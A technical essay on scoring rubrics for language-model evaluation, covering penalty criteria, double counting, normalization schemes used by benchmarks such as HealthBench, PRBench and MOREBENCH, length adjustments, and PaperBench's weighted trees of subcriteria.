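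When penalties are rare, pooling them with other criteria can hide a judge's errors on them. If 9% of the criteria are penalties, a judge that gets every one of them backwards and is right on 90% of the rest reaches 82% overall. A more useful check would report, for penalties alone, the share of real faults the judge catches and the share of clean answers it wrongly penalizes. Accuracy on penalties alone would not be enough, because most answers avoid most faults, so a judge that always returned "false" would usually be right.

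Two other studies of judges used only positive weights. The grading software in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has separate definitions for negative criteria, but the comparison included no such criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared cheap judges with the majority vote of three stronger models. On science questions, 19.8% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts were "met" when the majority verdict was "not met", and 4.4% were the reverse. This bias toward "met" raises scores on positive criteria. If it carried over to penalties, the judge would often deduct points for faults that weren't there, but data without negative weights can't show whether it does.

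### Harmful acts, irrelevant content and omissions

Experts write penalties for quite different things, and some are easier to grade than others.

The clearest penalties describe a harmful act or a false statement. Examples are criterion E in the fever rubric and the *LEXRUBRIC* penalty for advising the user to admit a loan. In another *LEXRUBRIC* question, Qian receives a package by mistake, believes it is his, and later refuses to return it. An answer loses 5 points if it calls the refusal fraud. The judge can apply such penalties by looking for a particular piece of advice or claim. The rubric writer mainly has to think of the different ways an answer could word it. A penalty for recommending aspirin, for example, should probably also cover acetylsalicylic acid, since an answer can use either name.

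Other penalties discourage irrelevant content. *PRBench* gives the example "The response discusses IRC Section 355", for a question to which that section of the US tax code is irrelevant. This criterion is very easy to grade because the expert has already decided that the section is irrelevant, so the judge doesn't need to know what it covers. But the penalty doesn't apply to an answer that discusses a different irrelevant section. A broader criterion, such as "Is overly verbose" in the *RubricHub* instructions, covers more tangents, but two careful judges could easily disagree about whether an answer meets it.

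A penalty criterion can also describe an omission. In the HealthBench question about neck pain, an answer loses 5 points for not advising the user to seek professional help if certain symptoms appear. To apply this penalty, the judge has to search the whole answer and conclude that the advice is missing.

Judges can be bad at noticing omissions, according to *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026). Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit on a criterion and had a stronger model delete everything the criterion required, leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the answers it had credited when intact, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. These criteria rewarded required content, but a judge that gives credit for deleted advice would presumably also fail to apply a penalty for omitting it.

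*PRBench* is not entirely consistent about omissions. It defines "detrimental" criteria as covering significant errors "or omissions", but it also requires every criterion to check for the presence of something, good or bad. The second rule is better for the judge. "Advises seeking help for new numbness" at +5 checks for the same content as the HealthBench penalty without the double negative.

### When a penalty counts the same failure twice

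An omission penalty causes more trouble when the rubric already has a positive criterion for the same content. Suppose the physician adds a criterion G to the fever rubric, which deducts 5 points if the answer does not send the parent to urgent care. Criterion A already gives 10 points for doing so. Let $a$ be 1 if the answer sends the parent to urgent care and 0 if not. Together the two criteria contribute

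$$10a - 5(1-a) = 15a - 5 .$$

This is the same as a single positive criterion worth 15 points, with 5 points subtracted from every answer. The physician has raised the weight of urgent care by half, perhaps without noticing.

Gunjal and colleagues' rubric for sodium bicarbonate dosing counts the same omission twice, on a small scale. An answer earns 4 points for explaining that doctors give only part of the calculated dose at first, to avoid the complications of rapid overcorrection. It loses 1 point if it "does not mention" the risks of rapid overcorrection. An answer that ignores the subject therefore scores 5 points lower than one that covers it. Their instructions for the model that wrote the rubrics make this overlap likely, because every pitfall has to begin with either "Does not mention" or "Recommends". Fan and Yoon's rubric template for PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical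 abstracts, has a similar overlap. One criterion rewards accurate use of the evidence in the abstract, and another penalizes a missing or generic rationale.

*PRBench* forbids redundant criteria so that a model does not lose points twice for one mistake, and *LEXRUBRIC* has a similar rule. But a positive criterion and a penalty on the same subject are not always redundant. For the question about Qian, an answer earns 7 points if it clearly rejects the view that he committed fraud and loses 5 if it calls his refusal fraud. An evasive answer gets 0. Together, the two criteria distinguish correct, evasive and wrong answers, which a single yes-or-no criterion cannot do.

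The HealthBench rubric for the hemophilia patient similarly rewards an early call for help but penalizes only an answer that never directs the clinician to emergency help. An answer that mentions emergency help only at the end gets 0 from the two criteria. A penalty is redundant if every answer that misses the positive criterion also triggers the penalty. In that case, the writer can drop the penalty and, if necessary, raise the positive weight.

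Sometimes the scale doesn't allow a large enough weight on a single criterion. Criterion A is already at the +10 maximum, so the physician could not use it alone to break the tie between R1 and R2. Adding criterion G breaks the tie by lowering R2 from 10 points to 5. Counting the omission twice gets around the limit, but anyone reading the rubric will see a weight of 10 where the effective value is 15.

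### Deducting for a fault or paying for its absence

A rubric writer can deduct $w$ points for a fault or award $w$ points for avoiding it. Let $f$ be 1 if the fault is present and 0 if it is absent. The deduction contributes $-wf$. The award contributes

$$w(1-f) = w - wf .$$

The two scores differ by $w$ for every answer, whether or not the fault is present, so on any one prompt they give the same ranking and the same point gaps between answers. For the fever rubric, with 8 points for the aspirin and 4 for the dose, the difference is always 12.

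| Answer | Deducting for faults | Paying for avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| R1: urgent care only | 10 | 22 |
| R2: everything except urgent care | 10 | 22 |
| R3: everything, plus aspirin | 12 | 24 |
| R4: fluids, aspirin and a blind dose | −9 | 3 |
| R5: empty | 0 | 12 |

The empty answer now gets 12 of 32 points because it recommends no aspirin and gives no dose. R4 has a positive score even though it has both faults. The change is harmless if the raw totals are only used to compare answers to the same prompt, but it matters if anyone reads the score as a measure of quality or keeps only answers above a fixed threshold. It also matters if the totals are rescaled, because the two versions have different maximums.

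The weighted-sum reward that Gunjal and colleagues used gives a weight of 0.9 to avoiding each pitfall. Pitfalls make up about 16% of the total weight with the mix of labels in their medical rubrics. An empty answer could therefore receive up to that share of the reward, depending on how many pitfalls describe faults that it avoids by containing nothing. Each pitfall also has to be worded so that an answer meets it by avoiding the fault. The chemistry pitfall beginning "must not" works correctly with a weight of +0.9, but the bicarbonate pitfall beginning "Does not mention" would need rewriting, because an answer would otherwise earn 0.9 by leaving out the risks.

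The reward formula of Mahmoud and colleagues follows the same convention. It adds the absolute value of a negative weight when the fault is absent. Their data contained only positive weights, so this part of the formula had no effect.

Fan and Yoon score avoidance as well but then remove the payment. Each criterion has a reference value $b$, which is 0 for wanted content and 1 for a fault. It records how well an answer fulfills the criterion when the thing described is absent. If wanted content is absent, the criterion is unfulfilled; if a fault is absent, the criterion is completely fulfilled. With $m$ as the fulfillment score and $w$ as the size of the weight, a criterion contributes

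$$w(m-b) .$$

For wanted content, $b$ is 0 and the contribution is $wm$. For a fault, $m$ is $1-f$ and $b$ is 1, so the contribution is $w(1-f-1) = -wf$, the ordinary deduction. In the fever rubric, the reference values subtract 8 and 4 from every answer's score, which makes the right-hand column of the table equal to the left-hand one.

They do this because their judge gives three scores for each criterion: whether the answer fulfills it, whether the relevant content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, which makes sense only if a high score is good on every criterion, including penalties. The deduction for a fault then depends on the lowest of the three scores.

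### Why penalties are rare

Penalties make up 8.65% of the criteria in *MOREBENCH*, or about two per rubric. The philosophers who wrote them mostly meant them for serious faults. Nearly two-thirds of the penalties have the lowest possible weight, −3, while only 36% of the positive criteria have the highest, +3. Penalties are somewhat more common in Gunjal and colleagues' machine-written rubrics, where pitfalls make up 13.1% of the criteria in medicine and 14.5% in science.

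In *RubricHub*, 8.6% of the criteria require something to be absent and 90.2% require something to be present, according to figures that *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) attributes to Mahmoud and colleagues. The 8.6% is similar to the share in *MOREBENCH* partly by coincidence, because the two shares are defined differently. In the medical and science rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used, all weights are positive, so a criterion that requires something to be absent awards points for avoiding a fault instead of deducting points for committing it.

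Required content is easier to list than possible faults because there is a limited amount of it. A physician can write down what a parent needs to know about a baby's fever in four lines. But an answer might recommend aspirin, honey, an alcohol rub or waiting until morning, or give a made-up temperature threshold, and there are endless other possible faults. The physician has to guess which ones a language model will produce, and that depends on the model as much as on the medicine. A penalty for a fault that appears in no answer adds the same amount to every total, so it doesn't affect which answers training favors.

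This may explain why the pitfalls had no measurable effect in one experiment. Gunjal and colleagues trained one model on complete machine-written rubrics and another on the same rubrics without the pitfalls. Both scored 37.2% on 1,000 HealthBench prompts. They suggest that writing effective pitfalls requires anticipating a model's most common or most serious failures, which often takes human intuition and expertise, and that the machine-written ones may have been too vague or irrelevant. The one or two pitfalls in each rubric may also have had too little weight to matter. Either way, the result is weak evidence about penalties written by physicians.

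Reading real answers before writing penalties should help. Fan and Yoon do this automatically during training, using the policy's own answers to find criteria that are too vague. For a question about how much the tissue around the prostate moves, their method replaced a general penalty for overstating the evidence with one that named the unsupported claims about left-right and up-down movement. The specific version is easier to grade, but it only works for that question. A list of penalties can also go out of date during training, when the policy starts making new mistakes.

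Ryu and colleagues divide the answer into units of about one sentence, and a judge decides whether each unit is factually correct and whether it contributes enough to the required content. This method doesn't rely on a list of faults, so it can catch an error that nobody anticipated, if the judge knows enough to recognize it. An expert's list of faults is most valuable for errors that the judge would not recognize.

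### How large a penalty has to be

R3 scores higher than R1 because the 8-point deduction for aspirin is smaller than the 10 points from B, C and D. The right deduction depends on which answers the physician wants to rank above an otherwise perfect answer that recommends aspirin.

| The answer with aspirin should score below... | Deduction needed |
|---|---|
| the same answer without aspirin | more than 0 |
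| an answer that only sends the parent to urgent care | more than 10 |
| an empty answer | more than 20 |

The original −8 achieves only the first of these. If a physician thinks saying nothing is better than recommending aspirin to a baby, the deduction needs to be larger than all the positive points combined.

Published scales don't come close to that in a long rubric. In an average *MOREBENCH* rubric, the positive criteria are worth about 47 points and the penalties about 5, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and commits every listed fault still keeps about 89% of the positive points. In the *PRBench* rubric about a bank's reserves, eight of the positive criteria are worth 68 points together. An answer that met those eight and made a critically detrimental error, at −10, would still have 58.

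Designers also disagree about whether a serious fault should count for more than a missing essential. Fan and Yoon start with a weight of 8 for a contraindication, something the answer must not do, and 6 for a must-have criterion. Both sets of weights from Gunjal and colleagues give a pitfall less weight than an essential criterion.

In training, the size of a penalty also determines how often the policy can afford to commit the fault. Suppose a policy can write either short answers like R1, which score 10, or full answers, which score 20 but recommend aspirin with probability $p$. If the deduction is $w$, full answers score $20 - wp$ on average. They beat the short ones whenever

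$$p < \frac{10}{w} .$$

If the physician deducts 8 points for recommending aspirin, full answers score higher on average than short ones even if all of them recommend it. With a deduction of 20, full answers score higher on average as long as fewer than half recommend aspirin. The physician would have to deduct 1,000 points for short answers to score higher on average once more than 1% of full answers recommend it.

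This is a pessimistic case, because a policy can also learn to write full answers without aspirin, which score 20 whatever the deduction. The calculation applies best to faults that the policy can't easily separate from useful content. For example, if a model is often wrong about temperature thresholds, any threshold it gives might be wrong, and the penalty determines how much risk is worth taking.

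A deduction of hundreds of points is effectively a veto, and it makes the judge's mistakes much more harmful. Suppose the judge wrongly finds aspirin in 5% of clean answers. In a group of 16 clean answers to one prompt, there is a 56% chance that it wrongly penalizes at least one. A deduction of 8 points would take away less than that answer earned for sending the parent to urgent care, but a deduction of 1,000 would outweigh every other difference in the group.

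## Normalizing a score that has positive and negative points

R3's total of 12 is good on the fever rubric, where the maximum is 20, but it would be poor on a rubric worth 150 points. Averaging scores over many prompts therefore requires a common scale. When every weight is positive, as in PaperBench, dividing by the maximum is enough. With penalties, the lowest possible total is negative and differs from rubric to rubric, and benchmark designers have dealt with this in several ways.

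Let $P$ be the sum of the positive weights, $N$ the sum of the deductions written as a positive number, and $T$ the raw total. $T$ lies between $-N$ and $P$. For the fever rubric, $P$ is 20 and $N$ is 12.

| Method | Score | Range | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-sum | $T/P$ | $-N/P$ to 1 | Wang and colleagues, as a training reward |
| Positive-sum with clipping | $T/P$, with 0 in place of negative values | 0 to 1 | HealthBench, *PRBench* |
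| Min-max | $(T+N)/(P+N)$ | 0 to 1 | *PRBench*, for category scores |
| Absolute weights | $2(T+N)/(P+N) - 1$ | −1 to 1 | *MOREBENCH*, as printed |

The five fever answers then score as follows, with clipping applied to each answer.

| Answer | Raw total | Positive-sum | Clipped | Min-max | Absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: urgent care only | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| R2: everything except urgent care | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
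| R3: everything, plus aspirin | 12 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| R4: fluids, aspirin and a blind dose | −9 | −0.45 | 0 | 0.09 | −0.81 |
| R5: empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | −0.25 |

R3 comes first in every column. Apart from clipping, each method only rescales and shifts the totals, so it can't change the order of the answers to one prompt or the relative distances between them. If the weights rank the answer with aspirin first, it stays first after normalization. The choice of method matters when someone reads a single score as a measure of quality, or averages scores from rubrics with different penalties.

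### Dividing by the positive points

Under positive-sum normalization, an answer scores 1 if it meets every positive criterion and commits none of the listed faults. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, use this method to grade long reports by AI research agents. They leave deductions out of the denominator because avoiding a fault adds no points. The simplified formula in the paper's body divides by the sum of all the weights, with deductions as negative numbers, but their results use the corrected version. On the fever rubric, the simplified formula would divide by 20 − 12 = 8 and give R3 a score of 1.5. If the deductions totaled exactly 20, the formula would divide by zero, and if they totaled more, bad answers would score above good ones.

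The positive-sum scale has a fixed maximum but no fixed minimum. The worst possible answer to the fever question scores −0.60. If a rubric has one positive criterion worth 5 points and two penalties of 10 points each, an answer that commits both faults and does nothing right scores −4, which cancels out four perfect answers to other prompts. A physician who lists many serious faults and few wanted features for a prompt therefore gives it a large influence on the average, probably without meaning to.

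Wang and colleagues accept negative scores in their training reward. Two of their three datasets have rubrics with only positive weights, so scores there can't be negative, and positive-sum and min-max normalization are identical.

### Clipping each answer or the average

$T/P$ can't exceed 1, so only the lower limit matters when clipping a positive-sum score. The effect depends on whether the limit applies to each answer or to the average over all prompts, and accounts differ on which HealthBench does.

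*PRBench* follows HealthBench's scoring method, which it describes as averaging scores over prompts and then clipping a negative average to 0. *MOREBENCH* gives the same formula for HealthBench. However, Ravichandran and colleagues give pseudocode for HealthBench that clips each answer's score before averaging. The first version is probably right, since two teams that built benchmarks on the formula agree on it.

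If the five fever scores were one model's results on five prompts, their average would be 0.23, and clipping that average would change nothing. Clipping each score before averaging would change R4's −0.45 to 0 and raise the average to 0.32. Clipping each score can never lower a model's average, so it favors models that sometimes give very bad answers.

Differences in clipping could also distort comparisons between published results. Ravichandran and colleagues report a score of 0.68 for their medical assistant on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, and compare it with a published 0.46 for GPT-5. If they clipped each answer's score at zero, as in the pseudocode, and OpenAI clipped only the average, part of the gap comes from that difference. It is probably a small part, because an assistant that averages 0.68 can't have many answers below zero.

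Clipping each answer also gives R4 and R5 the same score, so advising a parent to give aspirin counts as no worse than saying nothing. The same happens with the hemophilia question from HealthBench. The assistant's answer gets −3 out of a possible 25 points, a score of −0.12. An empty answer would lose 10 points for not directing the clinician to emergency help and score −0.40. Clipping raises both scores to 0, so the assistant gets no credit for its advice on fluids.

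*MOREBENCH* criticizes HealthBench for losing information by clipping negative scores to zero, which gives an answer with no good points and no faults the same score as an answer with only faults. This criticism is correct if each answer's score is clipped. But the formula that *MOREBENCH* itself attributes to HealthBench clips only a model's average score, so individual answers keep their different scores and only models with averages below zero end up tied.

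Clipping each answer's score, rather than the average, has the advantage of stopping the answer that scored −4 from canceling out four perfect ones.

### Rescaling from the worst total to the best

*PRBench* uses min-max normalization when it scores categories of criteria separately, such as financial accuracy or risk disclosure. Every complete rubric in the benchmark has at least one positive criterion, but for some prompts a category contains only penalties, so $P$ is zero and $T/P$ is undefined. Min-max normalization still works because it divides by the difference between the best and worst possible totals.

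The two penalties in the fever rubric can serve as such a category. The formula becomes $(T+12)/12$, where $T$ now includes only the deductions. R1 and R2 score 1, R3 scores 0.33 and R4 scores 0. These scores fairly reflect the faults in each response, but the empty answer also scores 1.

On the whole rubric, an empty answer gets 0.38 for the same reason. Any answer that meets no criteria scores

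$$\frac{N}{P+N},$$

so the more an expert deducts for faults, the more a model earns by saying nothing. The average *MOREBENCH* rubric, with about 47 positive points and 5 points of deductions, would give an empty answer about 10%.

Min-max normalization gives the same score as rewording each penalty so that a response earns the points for avoiding the fault instead of losing them for committing it. Both methods add the size of each penalty to the response's total and to the maximum possible total.

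*PRBench* presents this as an advantage because the score no longer depends on whether an expert writes "recommends aspirin" at −8 or "avoids recommending aspirin" at +8. Under positive-sum normalization, rewording both penalties this way would raise R1 from 0.50 to 0.69 even if the answer stayed the same.

With min-max scoring, though, an expert can raise every model's score by adding penalties for mistakes that models don't make. Suppose the physician adds an 8-point penalty for advising the parent to wait until morning, and none of the five answers gives that advice. Positive-sum scores stay the same, but min-max scores rise, with R1 going from 0.69 to 0.75 and the empty answer from 0.38 to 0.50.

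Min-max normalization gives every category the same possible range, but a response that meets no criteria scores 0 in a category without penalties and 1 in a category with only penalties. This limits the claim in *PRBench* that min-max scores are more comparable across categories. *PRBench* notes that criteria for supplemental insight naturally carry smaller deductions than criteria for accuracy, so if a model scores higher on accuracy than on insight, the difference may come from the rubrics. Comparing two models within one category avoids this problem because the same criteria apply to both.

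### The formula in MOREBENCH

*MOREBENCH* divides by the sum of all weights without their signs. With $w_j$ for the weights, its printed formula is

$$s = \frac{\sum_j \operatorname{sgn}(w_j)\, r_j\, w_j}{\sum_j |w_j|}, \qquad r_j \in \{-1, 1\},$$

where sgn is 1 for a positive weight and −1 for a negative one. The paper describes $r_j$ as the fulfillment of a criterion. Taken literally, that would reward faults. The product of a weight and its own sign is always positive, so an answer that "fulfills" the aspirin penalty would gain 8 points.

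The formula makes sense only if $r_j$ means compliance, with 1 for having a wanted feature or avoiding a fault and −1 for the opposite. R1 then complies with criteria worth 22 points and fails criteria worth 10, so it scores 12/32, or 0.38. Every score equals $2m - 1$, where $m$ is the min-max score.

That still doesn't match the paper's description of the scale, in which a perfect response gets 100 and the worst possible one gets 0. Changing the −1 in the verdicts to 0 would produce such a scale, and would make this ordinary min-max normalization.

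The ambiguity affects how to read the results. To test the rubrics, experts wrote high-quality reasoning for 30 dilemmas, and it scored 0.53 on average. If the scale runs from −1 to 1, that reasoning complied with about 77% of the weight, which is reassuring about the rubrics. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, it complied with only 53% and missed nearly half of what the rubrics ask for.

### Averages over prompts with different penalties

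Under positive-sum normalization, one raw point changes a prompt's score by $1/P$. Under min-max normalization it changes the score by $1/(P+N)$, so prompts with large possible deductions count for less in the average. The two methods can therefore rank the same two models in opposite orders.

Suppose a benchmark consists of the fever question and a second prompt with 20 positive points and no penalties. Model X gets 10 points on the fever question and 14 on the second prompt, while model Y gets 15 and 10.

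| | Fever question | Other question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, positive-sum | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Model Y, positive-sum | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Model X, min-max | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Model Y, min-max | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Neither model commits a fault, but the presence of penalties in the fever rubric still determines which one wins. Model Y leads by 5 points on the fever question, which is 0.25 on the positive-sum scale and 0.16 on the min-max scale.

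Questions on which a model can do serious harm are likely to have the largest deductions. Min-max normalization gives each point on those questions the least influence, which a physician who writes heavy penalties would not want. Positive-sum normalization without clipping doesn't shrink the penalties, but a few prompts may then dominate the average.

### Scoring an error below an omission

All these methods deduct for faults through separate penalty criteria, but a cancer care benchmark from October 2026 builds the deduction into the verdict. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat. The judge chooses among four verdicts when grading decisions, use of evidence and assessment of the patient's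 condition.

| Verdict | Share of the criterion's points |
|---|---|
| Met | 1 |
| Partial, where the criterion allows it | 0.5 |
| Omission | 0 |
| Error | −0.5 |

All criteria within a category have equal weight, and the category score is their average on a scale of 100, clipped at 0 and 100 for each response. The expert doesn't need to write separate criteria for right and wrong answers, which removes a common source of double counting.

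The size of the deduction determines when guessing pays. If a model has probability $q$ of being right, an attempt earns on average

$$q - 0.5(1-q) = 1.5q - 0.5,$$

which is more than an omission earns whenever $q$ is above one third. A model that is 40% sure how far a tumor has spread should therefore guess. For guessing to pay only above 50%, an error would have to cost as much as a correct answer earns.

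In staging, the step that classifies how far the cancer has spread, 48.2% of the verdicts on decisions were errors and 3.1% were omissions. In follow-up care after treatment, the figures were 1.0% and 30.4%. Counting errors as 0 instead of deducting points for them would raise the average staging score by up to about 24 points out of 100, but the follow-up score by only half a point. The models' decision scores in staging ranged from 8.9 to 56.0, so the deduction accounts for a noticeable part of these low scores.

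Clipping negative totals to 0 again hides some of the errors. If a response gets one of four staging criteria right and the other three wrong, its total is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which clipping raises to 0, the same score as a response that doesn't attempt the question.

The extra verdicts are also harder to apply. The judge chose the same verdict as the clinicians 76.3% of the time on decisions, compared with 91.2% on safety criteria, where the only options are met and not met. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 77.6% of the decision verdicts, so most of the difficulty seems to come from distinguishing between the verdicts rather than from the judge.

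A response earns safety points for each constraint it complies with, much as it would under avoidance scoring. Average safety scores were high, between 77.5 and 97.1, but violations were frequent. Qwen3.6-27B, for example, averaged 78.8 on safety in staging while breaking at least one safety requirement in 91.5% of cases. Zhang and colleagues report this violation rate next to the average, so readers can see the problem.

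### Correcting for answer length

A longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria, and a rubric usually contains few penalties that extra length could trigger. Some benchmarks correct for this advantage after scoring.

*MOREBENCH* multiplies a model's average score by the ratio of a reference length, 1,000 characters, to the model's average length:

$$\bar{s}_{\text{LC}} = \bar{s} \cdot \frac{1000}{\bar{l}} .$$

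The correction halves the score of a model that writes 2,000 characters on average, so a model that doubles its length has to double its score to make up for it. This is severe, and it produces odd results at the extremes. A model that wrote about 20 characters and met no criteria would score about 0.10 for avoiding faults on a scale from 0 to 1, and the correction would raise this to 5. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correction would change its score from −0.80 to −40. Long answers would also help any model with a negative average by bringing its score closer to zero.

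OpenAI subtracts points instead. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced length-adjusted HealthBench scores and explains that unnecessarily long answers can raise scores without being more useful. OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings to estimate how many points extra length brings. With $S$ as the score out of 100 and $L$ as the length in characters, the adjusted score is

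$$S_{\text{adj}} = S - k\,\frac{L-2000}{500} .$$

The value of $k$ is 2.99 for HealthBench, 3.92 for HealthBench Hard, 1.47 for HealthBench Professional and 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus, which uses criteria that physicians agreed on. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points. Because the adjustment is linear, adjusting each answer's score and then averaging gives the same result as adjusting the average score.

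The HealthBench results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) show how much depends on it.

| Model | Average length | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest unadjusted score of the four models and the lowest adjusted one. GPT-5.6 Sol is 2.8 points behind GPT-5.5 before the adjustment and half a point ahead after it. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.6 Sol leads even before any adjustment, 64.1 to 57.2, with shorter answers.

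The same $k$ applies to every model, whether its extra text is useful warnings or padding. OpenAI estimated $k$ from its own models, so it may fit other developers' models less well. The adjustment also fails for very short answers, since an empty one would gain 12 points on HealthBench and almost 16 on HealthBench Hard.

*PRBench* plots its scores against answer length instead of adjusting them for it. On its finance questions, Kimi K2 Thinking scored about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 with much shorter answers. Readers can see this in the plot without having to accept a rule for how many points to deduct for extra characters.

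Anyone citing a HealthBench score now needs to specify its version. For GPT-5 on HealthBench Hard, Ravichandran and colleagues cite 46, while OpenAI later reported 41.6 without the length adjustment and 34.7 with it. The adjustment explains the drop from 41.6 to 34.7, but not the earlier drop from 46. OpenAI had also updated its implementation of the test and recomputed earlier models' scores. In September 2026, OpenAI revised the HealthBench scores for GPT-6 Astra after finding a misconfiguration in the evaluation.

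## Building weighted trees of subcriteria

PaperBench has no penalties, so it avoids most of these normalization problems. Its rubrics are hard to weight because they are so large. A physician can keep ten criteria in mind and adjust their points against one another, but nobody can do that with the 1,963 leaves of the largest PaperBench rubric. In a tree, the expert compares only a few neighboring requirements at a time, and each leaf's weight in the total score is calculated from those comparisons.

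### How PaperBench builds and grades a tree

For each paper, two research engineers at OpenAI drafted the rubric, colleagues reviewed it over several rounds, and one of the paper's original authors then corrected it. As Starace and colleagues describe it, the writers split the paper into its core contributions, then split each contribution into specific outcomes, such as fine-tuning a particular model with the settings the paper gives, until every leaf met the 15-minute limit. Meeting all of a node's children has to mean meeting the node itself, so the judge needs to grade only the leaves, and weighted averages give the scores of the nodes above them. A node's weight reflects how important the requirement is to the paper, not how hard it is to implement.

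One rubric, for a paper on reinforcement learning, has a node near the top with weight 3 for implementing the necessary methods. Several levels below it, a leaf requires the code to rescale each reward and sort it into one of 32 bins. A judge can check that in a few minutes, whereas checking that "the methods have been implemented" could take a day. Starace and colleagues expect that more reliable judges will not need criteria split so finely.

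The leaves come in three types. The agent must supply a script meant to carry out all the experiments. After the agent finishes, the graders copy its work to a fresh machine and run the script.

| Leaf type | What the judge checks | Leaves in all 20 rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Code Development | The source code appears to implement something correctly | 3,674 |
| Execution | A particular step ran when the graders ran the script | 4,076 |
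| Result Match | The output reproduces a particular finding | 566 |

Replication means matching a paper's results, so the 566 Result Match leaves would be enough in principle. The other two types give partial credit for work towards those results. Without them, an agent that wrote nine-tenths of the code correctly would often score zero, and the benchmark would not show progress until agents were nearly finished. An agent that writes correct code but never supplies the script can still pass Code Development leaves, though it gets zero on everything else.

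A rubric made only of Code Development leaves isn't sufficient, because a judge can't reliably tell whether code is correct by reading it. Starace and colleagues still offer such a version, PaperBench Code-Dev, because it needs no expensive hardware and cuts grading costs by about 85%. OpenAI's o1 model scored 43.4% on it and 24.4% on the full benchmark with the same agent software. The correlation between o1's two scores was only 0.48, so the code score accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the full score. This suggests that training on the code-only version is risky, although the evidence comes from a single model.

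The model scores are out of date, because several generations of models have appeared since April 2025. At that time, o1 scored 26.6% on three of the papers, while doctoral-level machine-learning researchers reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work.

### What a leaf is worth

The weights written in a tree are local, so the number beside a leaf says little about its influence on the final score. To find that influence, take each node on the way from the top to the leaf and divide its weight by the total weight of its sibling group, itself included. The *effective weight* of the leaf is the product of these shares:

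$$
e_\ell = \prod_{v \,\in\, \text{path to } \ell} \frac{w_v}{\sum_{u \,\in\, \text{siblings of } v} w_u} .
$$

This follows from the averaging, which multiplies a leaf's score by a share at each level up to the root. The final score is the sum of $e_\ell$ over the leaves that pass. Because the shares under every parent add up to 1, the effective weights of all the leaves do too.

Suppose a tree has two branches. Branch X has weight 2 and two equally weighted leaves, and branch Y has weight 1 and ten equally weighted leaves. Each X leaf is worth 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of the total score, and each Y leaf is worth 1/3 × 1/10 = 1/30.

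| Leaves passed | Score in the tree | Score if all twelve leaves counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| One X leaf | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Both X leaves | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| One Y leaf | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| All ten Y leaves | 0.33 | 0.83 |

An agent that does all of Y and none of X gets 0.33 instead of 0.83. The tree keeps many small checks from outweighing a large one, which matters for PaperBench. In its largest rubric, 1,815 of the 1,963 leaves check that a run took place and only 22 check a result. If every leaf had equal weight, results would make up 1.1% of the score. In another rubric, 872 of the 921 leaves concern code, so with equal weights an agent that never ran anything could score 95%. The number of leaves mostly reflects how many combinations of settings a paper tested, which is a poor guide to what matters in the paper.

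A tree also limits how much weight a subject gains by accident when the writer gives it many criteria. In the flat PanCanBench rubric on vegan diets, three criteria about digestive changes added up to almost as much as the most important item. If the writer had placed them under one parent, splitting the subject into three criteria would not have changed its total weight.

The fever rubric benefits in the same way. The physician can put criterion A, urgent care, in a branch with weight 2, and B, C and D together in a branch with weight 1. R1, which only sends the parent to urgent care, then scores 0.67, and R2, which does everything else, scores 0.33. Even if the physician added twenty more useful tips to the second branch, R2 could not score above 0.33. In the flat rubric, A would have needed more points than the scale allows.

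The drawback is that an important leaf can have almost no effect on the total score. Suppose one of the ten Y leaves checks that the agent used the correct dataset, without which its results are meaningless. Failing it lowers the total score by 0.03. If the expert raises its weight from 1 to 10 and leaves the other nine at 1, it is worth 10/19 of the branch, or 0.18 of the total. No weight can make it worth more than 0.33, the share of the whole branch. To go higher, the expert would have to raise the weight of branch Y, which also makes its nine minor leaves count for more, or move the leaf closer to the top.

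An expert who assigns weights among siblings never sees the product of the weights along a leaf's path, and so can easily overlook how little a deep leaf counts. With five levels and four equal siblings at each, a leaf is worth less than a thousandth of the score. A few lines of code can list the effective weights in order, and the expert can then check whether anything vital is near the bottom.

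Concentrating weight makes the score less sensitive to trivial criteria, but it also makes the score noisier because it depends on fewer verdicts. PaperBench's judge agreed with human graders on about 83% of leaves. If its mistakes are independent, they add noise with a standard deviation of 0.11 to a score from twelve equally weighted leaves. In the tree with branches X and Y, the standard deviation rises to 0.18, because a single mistake on an X leaf moves the score by a third of its range.

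Leaf weights also differ between papers. The average effective weight is 1 divided by the number of leaves, or 1.4% in the smallest PaperBench rubric and 0.05% in the largest. The benchmark score averages all papers equally, so a typical leaf in the smallest rubric affects it about 28 times as much as one in the largest.

### Fixed budgets for categories

A weighted tree can be shallow. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) presents MBABench-2.0, a benchmark of 101 tasks in which agents build financial models from scratch. For its two-level rubric, finance experts wrote 129 criteria, sorted them into 12 categories and gave each category a fixed percentage of the score.

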